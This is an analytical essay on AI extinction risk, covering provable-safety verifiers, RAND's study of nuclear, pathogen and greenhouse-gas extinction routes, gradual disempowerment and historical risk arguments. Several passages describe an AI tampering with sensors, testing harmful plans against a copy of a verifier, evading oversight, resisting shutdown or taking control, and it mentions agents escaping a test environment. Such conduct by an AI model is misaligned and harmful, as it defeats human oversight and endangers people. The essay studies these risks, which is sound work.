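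If Scientist AI worked, people could safely use a superintelligent predictor without fully understanding how it works. This would be strong evidence that goals matter more than opacity. If it failed because a goal emerged that nobody could see, both the goal and the opacity would have mattered.

### Proof in place of trust

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *Provably safe systems* (2023) with Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 paper described the chess-playing robot. They observe that a computation is dangerous only when it leads to a harmful action, so they would require AI systems, even "inscrutable" ones, to prove that the actions they recommend are safe. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI at a human level or beyond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro helped David Dalrymple write, describes a family of such methods and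 argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

These methods have three components. A world model is a mathematical description, which people can check, of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. (In Scientist AI, "world model" instead means a part of the system that produces theories.) A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification if the world model is correct.

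Suppose an opaque network controls the pump for a 100-litre water tank. Each minute it can add up to 10 litres, while between 2 and 5 litres drain out. The world model is

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

and the specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres. The verifier assumes the slowest drainage, so it approves an inflow only if the old level plus the inflow, minus 2, is at most 100. Otherwise the pump adds nothing. If the tank starts at or below 100 litres, it will still be there after one minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The tank can't overflow, whatever the network is computing or aiming at.

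The table shows three proposals when the tank holds 95 litres. The last column shows what happens if a leaf blocks the drain, which the world model doesn't allow for.

| Proposed inflow | Highest level in the world model | Decision | Actual level with a blocked drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 97 | Approve | 99 |
| 7 litres | 100 | Approve | 102 |
| 10 litres | 103 | Refuse | 95 |

The network can stay opaque because nobody has to trust it, but people must still be able to understand the world model, the specification and the proof.

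### What the proof leaves out

In the second row, the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also fail because it doesn't set a minimum level, so the network could let the tank run dry and leave a village without water. If the network could tamper with the gauge that measures the level, the verifier's calculations would be correct but based on a wrong number.

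The proven risk is therefore only part of the total. The chance that the system breaks its specification is at most the chance that it does so if the world model is right, plus the chance that the world model is wrong. If the proof puts the first at one in a million and the second is one in a hundred, the total could be just over one in a hundred. Proving a first number a thousand times smaller would hardly change that total.

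*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" advanced AI is feasible. He wrote that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. A water tank is much more likely to overflow because of a blocked drain or faulty gauge than because of new physics. But a superintelligence might find gaps in a world model that people would never run into by chance.

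How much these gaps matter depends on the system's goal. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. A system with no reason to prefer harmful plans would seldom propose one that got through. A system that could produce a million harmful plans and test them on a copy of the verifier would find about 100 that passed. An imperfect proof therefore protects people much better against a system that isn't trying to get around it, which is a reason to combine the two designs. Scientist AI could also consider several world models and block any action that was dangerous under a plausible one, such as a model in which leaves block drains.

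### What computer-checked proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make safety proofs increasingly routine, and this has partly happened. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes with proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker is a fairly small program that confirms that each step follows from the rules. A mathematician who trusts the checker and understands the theorem's statement can accept the result without knowing how the model found the proof. The model's opacity therefore hardly matters for judging whether such a proof is correct.

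*On Controllability of AI* also contains the objection that it is probably impossible to prove anything interesting about extremely complex systems. That is harder to defend now that AI can write such difficult proofs. The objection doesn't apply to the tank's verifier, which only proves something about each action, not about the network.

Better proofs don't supply the world model or the specification, though. A theorem about whole numbers can be proved without measuring anything, but to prove that a plan won't poison people, somebody must first describe water, human bodies and the people carrying out the plan mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. This is plausible for digital systems, whose makers define the rules, but much less plausible for societies. AI could draft the descriptions, but a proof checker can't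 check whether they match the world.

Software is therefore the obvious place to start. Developers could try to prove that an isolated test environment has no way out. Such a proof might have stopped the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment. It wouldn't have prevented the incidents in the UK institute's hacking exercise, because the testers had allowed internet access.

To test the approach, developers could give a verified system a limited job, publish its world model, and pay outsiders to try to make it break the specification with actions the verifier had approved. If this happened more often than the proof allowed, the world model would be missing something. Developers could then test the approach in harder settings, such as an automated laboratory. Success there would still be weak evidence about a superintelligence with access to the whole economy, because its world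 model would have to cover far more.

If the approach did work at that scale, a system could be opaque and have a bad goal without being able to kill everyone. The danger would then depend mainly on whether the system could bypass the verifier, or whether someone else ran a similar system without one.

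## RAND's test of whether every human could be killed

The extinction argument also assumes that a capable system could physically kill everyone if it tried. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption separately. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, summarised the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics.

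The RAND researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any available tool to kill them all. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or changes to the climate. They didn't ask whether a system would have the goal of killing everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

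Three failed scenarios wouldn't prove a hypothesis of this kind, since a fourth method might work, but one convincing scenario would refute it. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", it also stands if nobody can tell whether a scenario would kill everyone, and that outcome would offer little reassurance.

### Numbers and distance

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. Vermeer points out that if a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of people, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 5,000 survivors.

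It also matters where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a town of 10,000 would have about one survivor, who might never meet another. An island of 5,000 people that the disaster missed would have much better prospects.

Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities, and a disaster has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If an opponent then returns to each community and tries again with the same odds, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving both attempts, and the chance that all 1,000 are destroyed rises to about 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why dispersal protects people very well against a single disaster but poorly against an opponent that keeps looking for survivors.

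### Nuclear weapons

The team concluded that an AI able to launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold could cause a catastrophe, but probably not extinction. The explosions couldn't reach everyone. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

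The team considered three ways AI might cause such a war: a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI might gain unauthorised control. According to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), RAND's researchers thought that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change.

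RAND's conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on those safeguards, as the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in its 2025 reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. RAND's team considered deception and unauthorised control serious risks, but didn't call them existential, only because they thought people would probably survive a single nuclear winter. A more intelligent system wouldn't change that unless it also caused many more weapons to be built.

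### Engineered pathogens

Vermeer writes that the team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They thought it was probably possible to engineer pathogens that would kill almost everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. An AI system would have to reach those communities or kill them in some other way, after the people who ran the power stations and data centres it depends on had died.

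The full report is more guarded than Vermeer's summary. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team write that they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". This inconclusive result does not refute their hypothesis.

The RAND researchers also assumed that a system would need either human help or versatile robots to do the physical work. The Observatory replied that a system could hire or persuade people. Their help would make the early stages easier, but the system couldn't rely on it to kill the last survivors, because the helpers would be among the people it was trying to kill.

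### Deliberate warming

Vermeer's team didn't think faster warming from carbon dioxide would cause extinction, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth, even for isolated communities. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis.

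The hard part would be doing this without being stopped. A hidden industry making 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to make 300 million, and would have to evade international monitoring throughout. The team admitted it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in any of this. The gases would have the same effect whoever ordered them to be made, so AI would contribute mainly by organising the work and hiding its purpose.

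It is therefore physically possible to make the Earth uninhabitable with known chemistry, but only if somebody builds an enormous industry and everyone else fails to notice or stop it.

### What the system would need

RAND's team concluded that any attempt would fail unless the system had all four things in the table. The last two columns relate them to the causes other researchers have suggested.

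| Requirement | What it depends on | Where opacity matters |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Goals | Developers may be unable to read the objective |
| Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants | Capability, and the access people allow | People may trust a system whose aims they can't check |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | Capability and concealment | People may be unable to read the plan, but they can look for physical evidence of it |
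| The ability to operate without human maintainers | Capability, including robots and a power supply | It doesn't |

People could still detect an attack by an opaque AI, because inspectors can find a chemical plant and doctors can report an outbreak without knowing anything about neural networks. Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would work equally well whether the attacker was an opaque AI, an AI people could understand, or a group of humans.

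A system that killed its maintainers before it could replace them would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could operate without them, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. Current systems are a long way from meeting them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), before AI could cause a loss of control, it would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Running an economy without people isn't on that list, because a system could take control while people still did the work.

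Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. His physical findings don't settle whether to halt it, since two people could agree that extinction would be very hard to bring about and still disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of it was worth accepting.

### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory mainly objects that a system needn't kill everyone to take over. In May 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The raid killed roughly 0.01 per cent of the population, whereas RAND's scenarios require killing almost 100 per cent. Once in control, a system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

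A reader of the reply objected that taking control wouldn't make nuclear weapons more capable of killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. One answer was that whoever controls a population can order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest. The system also wouldn't need to act quickly.

The possibility of a system ruling openly is a serious problem for RAND's conclusion, because such a system wouldn't face several of the obstacles. It wouldn't need to hide a chemical industry from inspectors. It could build robots to replace its maintainers before it harmed anyone, and it could register and supply isolated communities instead of searching for them during a pandemic.

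But the Dutch example supports the claim about control better than the claim about extinction. Most of the Dutch population survived the occupation. Conquerors usually want the people they rule to work and pay taxes, and an AI system that didn't need human labour might lack that reason to keep people alive. It would still need some reason to kill them, or at least to use up the resources they live on.

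### Means that nobody has listed

RAND's team considered only threats people already know about, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use means people haven't thought of. The Observatory complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to three methods. Vermeer acknowledges that some people expect a superintelligence to use novel technology, such as nanotechnology, but his team didn't analyse such technology.

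Lists of this kind tend to be incomplete. Someone in 1900 listing ways to destroy a city would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. So RAND's findings can't show that extinction is impossible. But according to RAND's analysis, people would survive even the use of every nuclear warhead, so a revolutionary weapon wouldn't necessarily cause extinction. A new method would still have to reach scattered populations, and the AI system would have to survive without people.

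Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in 2026, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI on risks, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi", as Claims Journal also reports. The lack of a specific scenario is weak evidence for either view. People who expect an AI to outwit them shouldn't expect to know how, but they would be just as unable to describe a method if none existed. Anyone who argues that AI could kill everyone by unknown means has to base that argument on how capable the system would be, which is much harder to test than a claim about warheads or gases.

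### Killing people without aiming at them

RAND's team wrote that extinction would not be plausible in any of their scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". MIRI's argument doesn't require that intention, since an indifferent system could kill people just by using the land and energy they need.

MIRI's example of waste heat gives an idea of the scale involved. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. A planet's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the power it has to get rid of, so raising the average from 15 to 35 degrees Celsius would take about 30 per cent more power:

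(308 ÷ 288)⁴ ≈ 1.31

(The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.) That is around 37,000 terawatts, or more than 1,800 times what people use now. An industry doubling every year from today's level would get there in 11 years. Getting there within a year, as MIRI thinks possible, would require doubling about once a month. The calculation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would lower the power needed, and some people might still survive near the poles. Still, it shows that killing people as a side effect could take more capability than killing them deliberately, even though it requires no goal concerning people.

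For the warming scenario, RAND's team said extinction would require intent because work on that scale would have to be hidden from human observers. That reason no longer applies once people have lost control, because the system doesn't have to deceive observers who can't stop it. RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, is therefore too strict for a system that has already taken over. Such a system could cause extinction by pursuing a goal that used up what people need, if it gave too little weight to keeping them alive.

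### What happens to the survivors

The RAND team asked whether anyone would survive, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also ask what would happen to the survivors. They distinguish extinction from a permanent loss of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and they insist that each step towards any of these needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that a failure could spread from power stations to hospitals and food supplies doesn't show that people could never recover.

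They express this with a formula. Let p be the probability that AI contributes to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the probability that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. Let r be the probability of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for instance by gradually handing over control. The total risk is

p × (1 − Q) + r

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers. If p were 10 per cent, Q 95 per cent and r 1 per cent, the total would be 1.5 per cent. Better preparations for recovery that raised Q to 99 per cent would cut the total to 1.1 per cent. The preparations would not reduce r, because people who lose control gradually may never have a disaster to recover from.

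The proposed preparations, which people would have to make before a crisis, include independent backups, alternative means of communication, and ways of running essential services without AI. Having separate backups matters more than having many, because several could fail together if they all relied on the same electricity supply or network.

A group large enough to revive the species could still die out later. RAND's team accept this in the full report, where they write that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A small population with a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each decade would have about an 18 per cent chance of doing so within two centuries.

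Survivors' prospects also depend on whether the danger has passed. Warheads that exploded in a nuclear war can't explode again, and people can begin to rebuild. An AI system that caused a catastrophe might still be running, and it could interfere with rebuilding or attack the communities it missed. Survivors would then have to stop it to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this may take more than an off switch, because copies may be running in several countries and the survivors may depend on the same system for electricity or medicine.

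## Extinction without a rogue AI system

Most arguments that AI could cause extinction involve a system pursuing a goal its makers never intended. But humans might go extinct even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that nothing in the economy or government depended on humans. They could also use AI to make weapons, or follow an AI's plan without understanding its consequences.

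### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying, because the institutions depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

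A café sells coffee because its customers can pay, and most can pay because somebody needs their labour. If AI did their work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to pay people. People would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people need.

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Many states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government funded by taxes from AI companies and equipped with automated police would not need its citizens' work or consent.

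Ideologies have also needed people to spread them, so one that killed all its followers died out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers were dead. A harmless early example of AI systems picking up and repeating a pattern of behaviour is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

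### How people could hand over control

People would probably start handing control to AI because it performed well. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI makes better trades than any human, a politician's AI advisers win elections, and rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls. At first, people may lose out to other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could beat people working alone because they are more efficient, even if the teams' work departs from human values.

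Suppose two shipping companies must each decide whether to keep human managers who can overrule their AI. If both keep them, each company earns 10. If only one hands control to its AI, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. If both do, competition forces prices down and each earns 8. Each company earns more by handing over control, whatever the other does, but when both do so they earn less than if both had kept their managers.

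Students and employers may speed this up by no longer investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI more attractive. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying against rules that would slow it.

### From lost influence to lost food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment could lead to starvation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive.

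Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold while people's share of its income falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. People are then ten times richer and can afford far more manufactured goods. But factories can't make more land, and if rents also rise 1,000-fold, people can rent only a hundredth as much land as before. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land today, so people could starve while the economy boomed, unless they had learned to grow food in much less space.

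This calculation applies to people who rent. Someone who owned a farm could keep eating regardless of rents, so extinction requires the owners to lose their land as well. Duvenaud imagines a government or a wider economy that comes to treat it as "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever.

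Others are more certain. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* considers people unlikely to survive for long after losing control in this way. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination. He thinks this would become possible once automated industries could sustain one another without people. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) thinks people would probably live better than they do now during a transition lasting decades or centuries. Their survival after that would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and whether expanding elsewhere was easier for them than pricing people out.

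The step to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. Feeding a million people takes roughly 0.01 per cent of what it takes to feed everyone now, so the species could survive if even a very small share of resources still went to feeding people. In this scenario AI systems also do what their owners ask, and the owners would presumably ask for food. The more obedient the systems are, the harder it is to explain why every owner dies. A war between owners might kill them all, or pollution that no single company caused. The owners might also have lost control in practice while formally keeping it.

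### Owners, voters and laws

Whether ownership would protect people depends partly on who owns things. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why machines have tended to raise wages so far. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, hands become more valuable. Robots that can swing the hammers remove this limit, and nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Ownership could therefore keep income in human hands without most people receiving much of it. Trammell proposes a steep worldwide tax on capital. But his argument is about inequality, and it assumes that at least some people survive to own the capital.

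Beren doubts that the owners would keep their position. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but the new wealth went largely to people who built factories. If human owners lose 1 per cent of their remaining share of the economy to AI systems in each round of investment, they have 37 per cent of their original share after 100 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have less than 0.1 per cent after ten. But the aristocrats survived the loss of their dominance, which makes them an odd example to use as a warning about extinction.

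The losses also require AI systems to keep what they earn. A law could forbid this, but a system might still manage a fortune through a person who signs whatever it recommends. Shareholders already know little about their companies' daily operations.

Voters could demand a share of the income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Duvenaud adds that if the total payment is fixed, giving one group more leaves less for the others, and that governments may restrict protest when millions of unemployed people have time for it. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. It compares the future to states that live on oil, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman,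 whose governments spend much of their oil money on citizens while giving them little say. They are better evidence that people can lose political influence and keep their income. However, their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, which a fully automated state wouldn't.

In the shipping example, a fine of 5 for handing over control would reverse the decision. A company that kept its managers would earn 10 instead of 9 if its rival did the same, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival handed over control. But a rival in a country without the fine would still hand over control, earning 14 while the company facing the fine earned 4. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be temporary fixes unless countries coordinate.

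Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, and their fears can change events before the technology arrives, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but Jedlička doesn't conclude that people are safe, because it could itself bring serious conflict.

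Resistance would work best while employers and governments still needed people, but that may be when life is most comfortable and few see a reason to resist. Handing over decisions isn't dangerous in itself, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to take decisions back, replace the system or change the rules. A city that lets software run its traffic lights can return to timers if the software fails, but it would have more trouble taking back its whole administration after everyone who knew how to run it had retired.

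### Reading a network and understanding an economy

If every AI system were perfectly readable, the shipping companies' directors could see that their systems recommended dismissing the managers because it saved money. But the directors already knew that, and the earnings of 14, 10, 8 and 4 would stay the same, so they would make the same decision.

An economy is hard to understand for a different reason than a neural network is. Even when every participant's reasons are clear, the result depends on how millions of decisions affect one another. For example, a traffic jam can form that no driver wanted, even though each driver can explain why they took that road.

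Readable systems would still help somewhat. They could make supervision cheaper, so companies that kept human managers would be at less of a disadvantage to their rivals. They could also help people understand laws and contracts drafted by AI. But Kulveit and colleagues want to track warning signs that are mostly visible from outside the systems, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. Governments could start measuring these without any progress in interpretability.

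### Many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligence seizes the world's factories to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms weaken society over a long period, until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

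Her example is set in 2035. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch everyone, criminals break into household devices, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without a superintelligence.

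Small weaknesses can multiply. Suppose a country's emergency power, food reserves and hospitals each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a crisis. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. If growing dependence on AI raises each figure to 10 per cent, that chance rises to one in a thousand. In a real crisis the failures would probably be linked, making the combined risk higher still.

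Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide. This supports her claim that a collapse could be global, but it is weaker evidence that nobody would survive, because the least connected communities would also be the least exposed. Her scenario is better evidence for a permanent collapse, which she counts as an existential catastrophe, than for extinction.

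Engineers who understood how the trading programs worked might fix them before they destabilised a market. But the people spreading propaganda and attacking power grids are using AI that works as they intend, so engineers would have no malfunction to fix. To manage accumulating risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of local and regional bodies that monitor AI's effects, much as environmental agencies monitor pollution.

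### Dangerous tools in human hands

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out the argument that AI adds to the danger to humanity even if it never acts on its own. Other technologies, such as engineered plagues, could threaten humanity, and AI will speed up their development and put them within reach of more people.

Wider access matters because very few people want to kill everyone. Suppose one person in ten million does. If only 1,000 people have the skill to make a suitable weapon, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least one of them has the motive. If AI gives 100 million people the skill, about ten of them will have the motive.

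AI could also replace accomplices. Large projects have always needed many workers, and this has held back those that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 38,000. If AI cut the number to five, the chance would be 59 per cent. People who mean no harm could also cause an accident with a powerful technology they acquired before they could learn to handle it.

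AI Impacts also lists the objections that AI should speed up defences, which might include vaccines and better outbreak detection, and that the argument includes no estimate of how large the effect it identifies is. In its list of ten arguments, AI Impacts adds that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely, and that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon even with fairly advanced AI. Defences also don't have to save everyone to prevent extinction. The RAND researchers found that isolated survivors are the main obstacle to killing everyone, and a small group that released a plague might not live to search for them.

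Interpretability might help a company remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, but it wouldn't change what the user wants. Someone with their own copy of a model could even use the same tools to find and disable its safeguards.

### When people supply the goals

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power. People could supply the planning and understanding themselves and use AI only for the parts that need superhuman skill. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own; people chose the target and planned the attack. An intelligence agency could use a far more capable AI in the same way to break into foreign governments' systems and manipulate their officials, while the agency's staff decided when to strike and when to hide.

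This kind of disaster could come sooner than an AI takeover because it requires less of the AI. It may also be easier to prevent, because police can arrest the staff and intercept the messages between them, and because people think slowly, which limits how many systems they can direct. These limits apply even if the staff and the system together form the sort of agent that Carlsmith describes.

Someone who uses AI to seize power probably doesn't want everyone dead, since they would want to survive. The more likely result is that one person or group permanently disempowers everyone else. This could still lead to extinction if those in power killed the rest of humanity and were too few to sustain a population.

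Well-meaning people could also do enormous harm by following an AI's plan. Suppose a government asks a system with no goals of its own for the cheapest way to cool the planet, and the system returns the lowest-cost plan, which has 10,000 steps. One step releases a microbe that absorbs carbon dioxide but, years later, ruins the soil that crops grow in. Officials carry out the plan because each step looks reasonable.

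Greater transparency would help more here than in cases of deliberate misuse, because the officials would stop if they knew what the microbe would do. Reading the network might reveal that the system had predicted the damage and left it out of the plan. If the system had never considered the soil, reading the network would not reveal the damage, and the officials would need to test the microbe or use a better predictor. They would also have to be willing to pay for a more expensive plan.

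## How other extinction risks were argued

People argued about human extinction long before anyone built a capable AI system. In the 1940s, physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and worked out that it couldn't. Researchers have since put limits on the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, modelled the famine that might follow a nuclear war, and warned against creating an organism that doesn't yet exist. These dangers differ in how well people understand them and in whether anything would work against people's defences, so comparing them with AI can help show what is unusual about it.

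### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some physicists wondered whether an explosion could start nuclear reactions in the surrounding air. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the reactions heated the next layer of air enough to continue there, they might spread around the world and kill everyone.

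In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller at the Los Alamos laboratory reported on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions with the rate at which it loses energy as its electrons emit radiation, most of which escapes. The reactions can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They called the loss divided by the gain the safety factor, so the air cools whenever this number is above 1.

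Physicists checking whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release as much energy as the most dangerous kind, and that all of this energy would stay in place and heat the air. Even under these assumptions, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, so the reactions would die out.

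No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature anyway. To heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius that much, a bomb would have had to split about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel and put all the energy into the air. The first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Konopinski and his colleagues still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed more research. It released the model anyway, much as the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with its test. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists, because Häggström implies that they wrote their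 1946 report before the 1945 test.

In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) confirmed that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the air or the oceans. They calculated that for the oceans to ignite, they would need 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and the bomb would have to be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

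Physicists could use known physics to settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they already understood how nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons radiate. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst and still get a safe answer. It also helped that nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

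In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Physicists had also predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that he is glad they made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. Outstanding scientists made both predictions, so no one could have known from their reputations alone which one to trust.

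Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

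Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in New York at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. It also relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. It turned out to be harmless, since their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

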